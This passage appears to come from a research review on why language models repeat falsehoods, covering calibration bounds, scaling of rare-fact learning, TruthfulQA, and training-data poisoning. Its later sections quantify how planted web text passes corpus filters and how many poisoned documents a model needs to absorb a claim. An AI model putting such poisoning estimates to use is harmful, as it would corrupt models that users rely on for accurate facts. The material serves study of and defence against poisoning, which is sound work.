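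The bound holds because a calibrated model has to give unseen claims about as much total probability as they have in real text. The model cannot distinguish true unseen claims from false ones, and nearly all unseen claims are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

### Two hundred birthdays out of a thousand

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 correct statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. This share, the monofact rate, is 20%, so about one in five new birthday statements should be about a person whose birthday isn't in the corpus. A calibrated model that generates birthday statements puts about 20% of its probability on statements that aren't in the corpus. Since 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong, about 19.9% of the model's statements will be false, even though the corpus contains no false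 ones.

The 1,000 here are statements, not people. If the corpus covered 1,000 people, with 200 birthdays appearing once and 800 appearing five times each, it would contain 4,200 statements and the monofact rate would be only 4.8%.

The theorem allows a model to get the 200 rare birthdays right. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple, nearly calibrated model that reproduces every fact it has seen, including the monofacts, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over unseen claims. Its hallucination rate is no higher than the monofact rate, so nobody could prove a much stronger bound in general. The monofacts matter because they indicate how many facts are missing from the training data.

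The guarantee is also weaker than the example suggests. With 1,000 statements, the last term is 22%, which is enough to cancel the monofact rate. For birthdays, the third term is 300/364, or 82%, however large the corpus. The bound works better for claims such as what somebody ate for lunch, where and why, because they have far more false versions for every true one. Kalai and colleagues later proved a version that works for birthdays and also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. It subtracts 2/364 for the wrong dates and (35 + 6 ln n)/√n for sampling. With 100 million statements and a monofact rate of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model would make errors at least 18% of the time.

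*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to the idea that how often a model gives an answer should match its confidence in that answer. A model that is 70% confident in an answer is most accurate if it gives that answer every time, rather than 70% of the time. This is a good objection when the most likely answer is right, but it doesn't help with a stranger's birthday, where even the most likely date is almost certainly wrong. The model can avoid that error only by declining to answer, which Kalai and colleagues stress is possible. A program that answered from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor predictor of ordinary text.

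### Changing the monofact rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained them on true film records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the rate of false records to stay so far below the monofact rate without violating the bound.

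They then kept the monofact rate fixed and made the models overconfident by giving extra weight to some training records. Giving extra weight to 312 of the 5,000 records halved hallucination in some cases. The models put more probability on records they had seen and less on untested combinations.

Fine-tuning four older language models on invented biographies gave less uniform results. Lower monofact rates again meant fewer false statements. In T5-small, repeating a random 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%, although accuracy on direct questions then stopped improving. The same late repetition increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to modern chatbots. Repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination in those models, but only by 8% to 10%.

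All the training facts were true in these experiments. A random 5% of ordinary web text would include false documents, and repeating them would make the model more confident in their claims. Miao and Kearns suggest that repeating monofacts specifically might work better still. That would be riskier, because a false claim that appears once is hard to distinguish from a true one that does.

### Why models guess instead of expressing doubt

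A post-trained model could decline to answer when its probability is spread over 365 dates. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing always has a higher expected score than declining. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

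They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, an error costs nine points and a random birthday would lose 8.97 points on average, so the model should decline. This is an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under both scoring rules to measure the difference.

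Such a rule can discourage guessing, but it wouldn't stop a model from repeating a falsehood it is 95% confident in. Kalai and colleagues mention copied errors under the heading "garbage in, garbage out" but leave them out of their formal analysis.

### When the corpus agrees on a falsehood

Kalai and Vempala define calibration by comparing a model's probabilities with the frequency of claims in text. In their setting, every claim in the text is true, so a model that matches the text also matches the world. If the text contains errors, a model can be calibrated to it and still be badly wrong about the world.

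Suppose ten of the 800 repeated birthday statements give the same wrong date for a minor actor, and no other statement gives the actor's birthday. An ideal frequency-matching model assigns that date a probability of 100%. For someone missing from the corpus, it assigns each date about 0.3%. A user who discarded every answer below 50% would remove the guesses about people missing from the corpus but keep the false date for the actor.

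The table extends this to two of the medical claims for which Jia and colleagues estimated support ratios. The figures are for a hypothetical model that matches frequencies exactly and has had no post-training. The last column gives the chance that three further samples all match the model's most likely answer, which is the cube of that answer's probability.

| Question | Training text | Likeliest answer | Probability | Three more samples agree |
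|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's birthday | Nothing | Any date, almost certainly false | 0.3% | Almost never |
| Do vaccines cause autism? (Dolma) | 69% of documents reject it | No (true) | 69% | 33% |
| Does magnet therapy help arthritis? (C4) | 95% of documents support it | Yes (false) | 95% | 86% |
| The minor actor's birthday | Ten statements, all wrong | The wrong date | 100% | 100% |

The model would be more confident in the false claim about magnets than in the true answer about vaccines. Its confidence reflects how much disagreement the training text contains, so it is lower for famous myths that many people have argued about than for obscure ones that nobody has contradicted.

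A more cautious learner would also consider the number of statements. Suppose it starts with enough doubt to offset ten statements. After n statements that all agree, its confidence is n/(n + 10), which is 9% after one statement, 50% after ten, 82% after 45 and 99% after 1,000. Low confidence would then sometimes indicate thin evidence. But a confidence of 82% could come from 45 statements that all agree or from 10,000 statements of which 8,200 agree, and the user couldn't tell which.

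Real networks show some of this caution, as Izzo found with text that Pythia models had seen only once or twice. But a model that gives a false claim almost no probability will rarely assert it. By the time it asserts the claim regularly, most of the uncertainty that could have warned a user is gone. Models trained on thousands of documents about a planted claim mostly defended it when challenged.

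A model can be well calibrated and still be confident in falsehoods from its training text. If it gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence and 950 are right, it is calibrated on that set, but all 50 errors could be such falsehoods. Nakkiran and colleagues note that calibration depends on the set of questions, so a model that is calibrated on general trivia may be badly overconfident about alternative medicine.

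### Asking the same question again

Repeated sampling is good at detecting pure guesses, such as the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. It should be much less good at detecting errors that the model gives consistently.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested models from two families on 100 trivia questions. They compared each model's stated confidence with how well its answer agreed with additional samples from the same model. They scored both measures by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, where random guessing scores 0.5. Agreement with three additional samples scored 0.765 for one model and 0.790 for the other. All three additional samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's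 eight.

Meyer and colleagues take this as a sign that repeated sampling can amplify shared misconceptions. Some of the six unanimous errors may well be imitative falsehoods, but the evidence is thin, because the models could also have misunderstood the question. Stated confidence did much better here, at 0.956 and 0.937. But equivalent wordings of the request changed the stated figure for the same answer by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and moved 4% to 9% of answers across a cut-off of 0.8.

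A model can also be consistently wrong when it has the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, from July 2026, tested models on 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists and were followed by a fact that ruled one out. With only the two names to choose from, Gemini 3.1 Pro with little reasoning was wrong 2.5% of the time, and DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning was wrong 37.2% of the time. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time.

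The researchers also asked separately about the decisive fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning chose the wrong scientist 699 times, and in 61% of those cases it had answered both separate questions correctly. More reasoning reduced its error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% but slightly increased Gemini's. The proposed explanation is that associations common in pretraining, such as one between a scientist and an award, can override the fact in the question. The researchers couldn't see the companies' training data, so they didn't measure how common any association was.

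These errors were hard to detect from the model's uncertainty. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, three methods that look for signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between samples, had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.58. A checker that compared the answers with both scientists' profiles reached 0.987. The test shows that a model can be consistently wrong for reasons other than thin evidence. It doesn't show how confident a model is in a claim it learned from a false document, because it measured wrong choices between real people, often by models that could state the relevant facts.

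### Confidence in words

Most users see only the text of an answer, so the model's stated confidence is often their only signal of how reliable the answer is. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, tested this signal on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the OLMo, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They asked 200 questions, half of which had no factual answer because they concerned nonexistent people, fictional diseases, made-up citations or future events.

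The models stated higher confidence when they made something up. Across the four families, the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36, so a user would have done better by trusting the less confident answers. Meyer and colleagues found almost the reverse, probably in part because their questions were all about real subjects.

The probabilities behind the text were more useful. Mason and Anand measured the entropy of each token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.757. When they used it to choose which 30% of answers to check, overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 90.2%. Choosing the longest answers instead raised it to 87.6%, so entropy had only a small advantage over word count. On citations, entropy was misleading because it was lower for fake references than for real ones.

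Mason and Anand also offer a proof that nobody who sees only a model's text can verify its honesty. In one step, they imagine a question about a study by a "Dr. Yamamoto", who exists in one world and not in another. A model whose answer depends only on the question must behave the same way in both, so it can't be honest in both. But if Yamamoto had published a study, the training text might have mentioned it and produced a different model. The step therefore applies best to people so obscure that the corpus would be the same whether or not they existed.

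The falsehoods in this study were hallucinations in the narrow sense, because the researchers had invented many of the subjects. They may be a reasonable guide to rare subjects, since *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare ones. But they are a poor guide to falsehoods that the training text contains. A model that has learned a wrong date from ten statements that all agree should produce it with low entropy, just as it would a well-known true date.

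In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three freely available models which article of the EU's data protection law (GDPR) or its Saudi counterpart covered a given subject, and allowed them to reply that they were unsure or that no such article existed. On direct questions, the models cited the right article 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR, but only 7% to 40% for the Saudi law. Asking in Arabic or English made little difference, which suggests that the models had learned too little about the Saudi law.

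The models stated almost as much confidence in fabricated citations as in correct answers, averaging 0.91 and 0.95 respectively, and 91% of the fabrications came with a confidence of at least 0.8. Because of usage limits, Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned responses, including only 55 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the missing responses can't easily explain a pattern this strong.

Most of the errors Alrajeh measured were wrong article numbers. On questions about the Saudi law that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, which looks more like imprecise recall than copying. A few errors could be copied, since the models often attributed to the law deadlines that appear only in its implementing regulations, and web pages may make the same mistake. She checked the answers against the official texts but didn't search the training data for these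 errors.

Small models may state high confidence on almost any question. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right.

Part of the reason may be where models learn to talk about confidence. For each answer, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, retrieved ten training examples that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability and the model's reply. They estimated each example's influence on the stated confidence by comparing how training on that example and training on the reply would change the model. The examples about the subject had more influence in about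 44% of comparisons for OLMo2-13B and about 59% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model's stated confidence therefore seems to have depended more on text that uses the language of confidence than on text about the question.

These estimates are rough because the researchers found the examples by matching words and didn't retrain the models without them. Leaving the stated confidence number out of the calculation hardly changed the results. Xia and colleagues see this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the method mostly measures influence on the question and the prompt rather than on the stated confidence.

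## Does scale dilute or entrench rare errors?

Most experiments on false training text use models far smaller than the ones people talk to. A larger model trained on more text might not learn a rare falsehood because it makes up a smaller share of the data, or the model might have enough capacity to memorize it.

### Ten times the model, ten times the text

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and another with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per document, the corpora contain 20 million and 200 million documents. In the smaller corpus, 200 documents make a certain false claim and 300 give the true answer.

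The outcome depends on what the 180 million new documents contain. They may not mention the subject, for example if the claim comes from a single batch of planted pages about an obscure company. They may contain the same proportion of false claims to rebuttals as the old documents, as with a myth that people keep spreading and rebutting. Or they may add only rebuttals, because fact-checkers have noticed the claim.

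| | Smaller corpus | Larger corpus, count fixed | Larger corpus, share fixed | Larger corpus, competing text grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False documents | 200 | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |
| True documents | 300 | 300 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| False documents as a share of the corpus | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| Support ratio | 40% | 40% | 40% | 6% |

On the balance view, only the bottom row matters. A model that matches the frequencies in its training data gives the false answer in 40% of samples, or in 6% if the competing text grows.

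On the exposure view, the number of false documents, in the top row, matters. If the share is fixed, the larger model should assert the claim more often because it has trained on ten times as many false documents, and the extra rebuttals should make no difference. The formula that Christoph and colleagues fitted to facts in Wikipedia gives a 53% chance of learning a fact from 200 exposures and a 65% chance from 2,000. If larger models also need fewer exposures to learn a fact, the larger model should assert the claim more often in all three cases.

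On both views, a fixed number of false documents keeps its full effect when the extra training text is about other subjects, as in the backdoor experiments.

On the consistency view, the effect of the 1,800 new false documents in the fixed-share case depends on whether they repeat the original error. If they all do, that error keeps its 40% share. If they are spread evenly over nine other wrong answers, its share falls to 4%. Increasing model size alone shouldn't make a model favor the truth over a single false rule, and Krestnikov found no such effect in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. On the source view, the result depends on where the new documents come from. A larger model may also be better at telling sources apart, which would weaken a falsehood found only on unreliable sites and strengthen one found in a respected journal.

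### Larger models once scored as less truthful

The best-known evidence that scale makes falsehoods worse comes from TruthfulQA (Lin et al., 2021), a set of 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. Lin and colleagues tried many candidate questions on the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them.

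An answer counted as truthful if it stated nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The researchers scored informativeness separately. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, the largest GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative.

The largest model in a family was generally the least truthful. Among the GPT-Neo/J models, which are open models similar to GPT-3, the largest was 17% less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

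As the mirror example suggests, small models did well partly because their answers missed the point of the questions. Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version, which ruled out evasion by comparing the probabilities a model gave to prepared true and false answers. Larger models still did worse, but no model did significantly better than random guessing. The researchers had also chosen many of the questions because the largest GPT-3 got them wrong, which could explain its poor score but doesn't so easily explain the same trend in other model families. Odd wording isn't a good explanation either, since larger models did better on questions with the same syntax that didn't involve misconceptions.

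On the balance view, a larger model fits its training text more closely, so it becomes less truthful on questions where the false answer is more common in that text and more truthful where the true answer is more common. A benchmark built from questions that a large model got wrong will contain mostly the first kind. The result therefore doesn't show that larger models are less truthful in general. It is also weak evidence about rare claims, because popular misconceptions are frequent in training data, as *HalluLens* (2025) points out.

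Lin and colleagues soon added results for newer models, including WebGPT, which could search the web, and InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The new methods raised scores, but even the best model remained far below the human participant. In 2025 the benchmark's creators released a version in which a model chooses between one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models come close to the human score on this version. But these models differ from GPT-3 in their training data and post-training as well as their size, so their scores can't show whether a larger model would still repeat more misconceptions if it had only been pretrained.

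High scores have also become harder to interpret. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations. From the answers alone, without the questions, it correctly labelled 68.9% as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 62.5% when the count of negations was left out. Some of this is unavoidable, because the right response to a myth is often "no". The researchers then removed the pairs whose surface features most clearly revealed which answer was true, and the classifier could barely tell true answers from false ones in the remaining 476 of 790 pairs.

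*HalluLens* notes that some of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong or out of date, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that the benchmark's questions have leaked into training data. Outsiders who checked the original reference answers for Lin and colleagues disagreed with 6% to 7% of them, so small differences between models near the top mean little.

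A low score still shows that a model repeats myths whose corrections are easy to find. Testing one model on the cleaned pairs before and after post-training would also be a reasonable way to measure how post-training affects well-known misconceptions. A high score gives no evidence about how the model handles falsehoods that nobody has thought to put in a benchmark.

### Larger models recall rarer papers

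Better evidence exists on how size affects the recall of rare truths. *Predictable Confabulations* reports an experiment in which 38 models had to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked each reference's title, authors, year and other details against databases, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. The two results were combined into a score from 0 to 1.

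The main analysis covers 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. All were dense models, which use every parameter for every token. The fitted formula is

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The two variables explain 60% of the variation in scores across models and topics, and size alone explains 42%.

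For a topic with 1,000 published works, the formula gives a score of 0.08 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.27 for one with 80 billion. For a topic with a million works, the scores are 0.25 and 0.60. The larger model scores about the same on the rare topic as the smaller model does on the common one.

Llama 3.1 405B also recalled less-cited papers than Llama 3.1 8B did. Among the references each model recalled correctly, the median paper had 806 citations for the 405B model and 2,419 for the 8B model.

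These results are correlational, and larger models may also have had better training data. The researchers couldn't inspect that data, so they used the number of published works as a rough substitute. It is rough because the existence of a thousand papers on a topic doesn't mean that any one of them appears a thousand times in a corpus.

If a larger model can recall rarer truths, it can presumably recall rarer falsehoods too. *Predictable Confabulations* didn't test false claims, so this is an inference. The training loss doesn't depend on whether a statement is true, so extra capacity should help a model store both. But the gain may be smaller for falsehoods, because a true statement usually fits with the rest of the corpus, while a false one may conflict with it or appear on pages that the model has learned to associate with errors.

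Even if the inference is only partly right, the mix of errors should change as models grow. In the reference test, the automated service could not verify 42% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 13% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Larger models evidently invent less. Suppose a small model makes 40 invented errors and 2 copied ones in 100 answers, while a large model makes 13 and 4. The large model is much more accurate, but copied falsehoods, which repeated sampling is least likely to catch, make up 24% of its errors, compared with 5% of the small model's.

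### Why rare material survives in a larger model

The obvious explanation for better recall is that larger models have more room. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, made this precise for a simple linear network that learns several tasks at once. Each task has a number of features, which are patterns the network can learn in order to reduce its error. The researchers define a feature's utility as

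utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature reduces the error on that task

and prove that the best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility.

Suppose a common task makes up 92% of the data and a rare one 8%, and that each task's features reduce its error by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A feature's utility is its error reduction multiplied by its task's share of the data, so the common task's features have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has 0.08. A network with room for three features uses all three for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, however long it trains. With room for a fourth, it also learns the rare task's best feature.

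To learn a rare task, a network needs enough capacity, but it must also retain what it learns from one rare example until the next. In a small network, common examples keep changing the same parameters and undo that learning. A larger network has already learned the common tasks well, so common examples change its parameters only slightly, and the small gains from rare examples can accumulate.

Huang and colleagues tested this in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma. They added two invented tasks that ordinary text was unlikely to contain. In one, the model had to compare two arbitrary tokens according to a hidden ordering. The examples appeared at rates from about a thousand per batch down to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. They also solved examples they hadn't seen, so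 they had learned the rule and not just memorised the answers.

The models also learned the task less well when the researchers delivered 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in each batch, keeping the total the same. Larger models retained more between deliveries. In a 20-million-parameter model, the adjustments from ordinary text often pointed towards or away from the task, which made its learning erratic, while in a 1-billion-parameter model they were almost unrelated to the task.

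If the number of false documents stays fixed while the corpus grows tenfold, the model processes ten times as much other text between one false document and the next. A small model would forget more in that time, but a larger one might not.

The experiment tested rules rather than isolated facts, so it resembles a rare but coherent error more closely than a false birthplace. The corpus also contained nothing that contradicted the invented tasks. Huang and colleagues caution that they didn't test very large models or models trained for much longer than usual.

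### A threshold that falls as models grow

How these effects combine depends on how quickly the necessary frequency falls with size. Gu and colleagues, who found that a small model memorised almost no biographies below a certain share of the mixture, derived an estimate. They assume that the lowest loss a model can reach on web text falls with its size M as

loss = constant + A/M^α

The benefit of slightly more capacity is the slope of this curve, which is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). As a model grows, extra capacity helps less with ordinary web text, so storing rarer facts becomes worthwhile. A fact should therefore be worth storing if its frequency is above a threshold that is also proportional to 1/M^(α+1).

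To test a theory of how model size affects the learning of rare facts, researchers mixed 10,000 invented biographies into web text, with some appearing much more often than others. For each model size M, they found the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80%. This threshold fell as 1/M^1.152, fairly close to the predicted exponent of 1.283. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts about 14 times rarer.

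Existing models in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families showed a similar pattern. Larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects than smaller models could, though the rate of improvement with size differed between families. The team measured popularity by Wikipedia page views because they couldn't count the facts in the training data.

Another experiment confirms that the frequency of each fact matters, not just the size of the dataset. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers discarded nearly half of them, so that each remaining one appeared more often, the model's accuracy on the full set, including the discarded biographies, rose to about 40%.

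The estimate can be applied to the three cases. The number of documents a model needs is the threshold frequency multiplied by the size of the corpus:

documents needed ∝ corpus size / M^1.152

If the model and the corpus both grow tenfold, the number of documents needed to learn an answer falls to 10/14, or about 70%, of what it was. Suppose the 1-billion-parameter model needed 250 documents to learn an answer, and its corpus had 300 documents giving the true answer and 200 giving a false one. It would learn only the true answer. The 10-billion-parameter model would need only about 176 documents, so it would learn both answers and could repeat the false one, even if the larger corpus had no new documents on the subject.

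If the false claim's share stays fixed, it appears in 2,000 documents, far above the threshold. If the competing text grows, the larger model still learns the falsehood from its 200 documents but also learns the true answer from 3,000. The threshold only determines whether the model can store the claim. The model's preference between the two answers would depend on the competing text, and neither Gu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues included any.

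The formula is consistent with both the near-constant number of documents needed for a backdoor when models grew with their corpora and the dilution that Wei and colleagues found at a fixed model size. They also found that, among models trained on the same 500 billion tokens, the one with 8 billion parameters memorised more than the one with 1 billion at the same number of copies, and its memorisation was detectable from fewer copies.

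Dilution therefore depends on whether the text grows faster than the model. If the corpus grows a hundredfold and the model only tenfold, a claim needs about seven times as many documents. Many developers now train models on far more than the 20 tokens per parameter used in the main backdoor experiments. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. A fixed batch of false documents may be less effective in such a model than the backdoor results suggest.

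This extrapolates from uniform, invented biographies to claims of every kind. Real facts differ in how hard they are to learn, and Gu and colleagues expect the thresholds to be less visible in varied text. There was also little dilution in the backdoor experiments when the amount of text for a given model size varied fourfold, so the formula can't fully explain how triggers behave.

### Larger models and general damage

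Poisoned text can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* measures this damage in models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. If ε is the share of training tokens that are poisoned, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly follows

increase ≈ C × ε^a

Both the constant C and the exponent a rose with model size. This may look like simple evidence that larger models are more fragile, but the two changes work in opposite directions when there is little poison. A higher constant means more damage at every rate, whereas a higher exponent means that the damage shrinks faster as the rate falls. The values in this table are invented to show the effect:

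| Poisoned share of tokens | Increase in perplexity, smaller model (C = 1, a = 0.8) | Increase in perplexity, larger model (C = 4, a = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 32% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.02% |

Damage to the larger model is twice that to the smaller one at a rate of 10%, but only about a quarter as much at 0.01%. If the law held at very low rates, a higher exponent would outweigh any increase in the constant at low enough rates.

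The researchers warn that the law may not hold at arbitrarily low rates. They used higher rates than the backdoor studies did because they wanted to measure overall damage. The law's constant and exponent also changed during training. Larger models in the study had longer training runs, so size wasn't the only difference between them.

The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which is unusual. A standard analysis, which assumes that the model has reached its best loss on clean text and responds smoothly to poison, gives an exponent of 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The proposed explanation is that a model learns from some rare but informative examples only late in training, while longer training also gives the poison more influence. The researchers proved that this kind of trade-off produces fractional exponents in a simplified model, but it is still a hypothesis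 that the same explanation applies to real language models.

Even a reliable law for general damage wouldn't predict whether a model adopts a particular false claim. The poisons used here, gibberish and French text, can make a model worse at predicting English without teaching it anything false about the world.

A model can also start asserting a falsehood with almost no change in its perplexity. Suppose a clean test set of a million tokens contains a certain question, with its true answer, ten times. A planted claim cuts the probability of the true answer from 90% to 10%, so the model now usually gives the false one. The loss on each of those ten answers rises by ln 9, or about 2.2. Averaged over the million tokens, the increase is 0.000022, which raises perplexity by about 0.002%.

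## What rare falsehoods mean for honesty and for defence

A developer who can't spot an absorbed falsehood from a model's perplexity might hope that training the model to be honest would at least stop it from repeating the claim. There is a short argument that it wouldn't:

1. An honest model asserts what it represents as true.
2. A model that has absorbed a falsehood represents that falsehood as true.
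3. Training for honesty changes which of its representations a model asserts, but not the representations themselves.

If all three are true, training for honesty alone leaves the falsehood in the model's answers. A lie detector that compared those answers with the model's internal activity would find nothing wrong, because the two would agree.

### Testing the premises

The premise about what an honest model asserts is mostly a definition, which separates honesty from accuracy. Somebody who gives wrong directions in good faith isn't lying, but the answer would still count as false on TruthfulQA. The definition leaves open how strongly a model must favour a claim before it can honestly assert it. A model that gives one date a probability of 60% could name that date and add that the date is uncertain. A stricter standard would also require it to say how good its evidence is, but a model that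 is certain of a birthday after ten matching pages may have no way to detect that there were only ten.

A language model represents some of the falsehoods it absorbs as true, but not all of them. When researchers planted claims in Llama 3.3 70B, the plausible ones mostly looked like ordinary knowledge inside the network, while the less plausible ones didn't. Joshi and colleagues' small network computed both the true and the false answer, then output the one that suited the named agent. If a large model repeats a myth only because the question reads like a forum post, it already has the truth available, and honesty training could well fix the answer.

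Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, argue that models often have the right answer without giving it. They tested models on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects. Qwen3-4B answered 13% of the questions correctly, but when they used beam search, a decoding method that keeps several of the most probable answers instead of one, the correct answer was among its 50 candidates for 32% of the questions. They take such gaps as a sign that the model had learned the facts.

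That seems generous. When the model was asked what Yungay is the capital of, the right answer, Yungay Province, came 29th with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. A model could produce it by repeating the town's name and adding "Province". Fifty guesses at a film's genre will also often include the right one by chance. An honest model in this position should say it doesn't know.

Reasoning didn't recover the missing answers. A prompt to think step by step lowered accuracy on PopQA from 13.1% to 10.9% for Qwen3-4B and raised it only from 23.7% to 24.3% for Llama 3 8B. Reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 much more when it had to choose between two similar scientists, probably because it could often state the decisive fact and only had to use it. A single wrong date gives a model nothing to reason from. Looking the date up would help, and honesty then requires a model that accepts the correction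 to report it, even if it contradicts the model's earlier answer.

The assumption that honesty training does not change a model's representations is a simplification. Graders reward answers they believe are correct, so honesty training also teaches the model some facts. This helps with famous myths but not with obscure falsehoods or ones the graders believe themselves. The argument is therefore strongest for falsehoods that are obscure, plausible and uncontradicted. To remove these, a developer has to change what the model learns or give it more accurate text to read.

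### What each defence changes

Suppose 250 documents in a corpus say a mineral water cures gout, and 200 of them are copies of one shop's page. Another 50 documents say it doesn't. The table shows how some defences would change these numbers. The source filtering row assumes the filter removes 80% of the false documents and 20% of the true ones.

| Defence | False documents | True documents | Support ratio |
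|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 50 | 83% |
| Filter out unreliable sources | 50 | 40 | 56% |
| Remove exact duplicates | 51 | 50 | 50% |
| Add 450 correct documents | 250 | 500 | 33% |
| Delete everything on the subject | 0 | 0 | – |

On the exposure view, filtering and deduplication both help a lot, while adding correct text does nothing. On the balance view, adding correct text is the best option that still leaves the model knowing something about the water. On the source view, filtering may help less than expected from the number of pages removed, because the model was already discounting some of them. On the consistency view, it is better to add text that makes the false claim lead to a visible contradiction, as the cross-checks did in Krestnikov's mathematical problems.

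Abstention, retrieval and training against likely wrong answers leave the corpus as it is and act on the model or its prompt instead.

### How much planted text gets through

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed that outsiders could get text of their choice into datasets that developers were then using. Many of the ten popular datasets they examined were not fixed copies, so the content could change before a developer collected it. The team knew of no real attack of this kind. They proposed checking the integrity of downloaded material, and delaying or randomising snapshots so that moderators could undo vandalism first.

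Those defences suit well-known sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. About 97% come from Common Crawl's general web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in public comments would end up in such a corpus. They call the analysis HalfLife. They worked on stored copies of pages, so they posted nothing on live sites, and multiplied three probabilities:

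P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The filtering figure combines three steps. Simple rules about features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a language check passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the remainder. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. Together, the filters kept about 5% of the pages. Pages with their ordinary comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the planted text was not the reason most pages were discarded.

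At a success rate of 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. That estimate comes from a single pipeline and may be too low, because some sites block automated posts in ways that aren't visible in a stored page.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for planted text in a real corpus. Some website owners use tools that trap AI crawlers in mazes of generated nonsense. Two Common Crawl collections had captured 36 pages from one such maze, and the researchers found one of them among more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, an open corpus built from those crawls. FineWeb's language filter had classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence. Flawed computer code passed filtering far more often. In the researchers' reproduction of a code filter, 93.6% of one tool's output survived, despite a defect rate of 66.5% in the code they audited. Filters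 like these check whether text looks like normal English or code, so a well-written falsehood can pass them.

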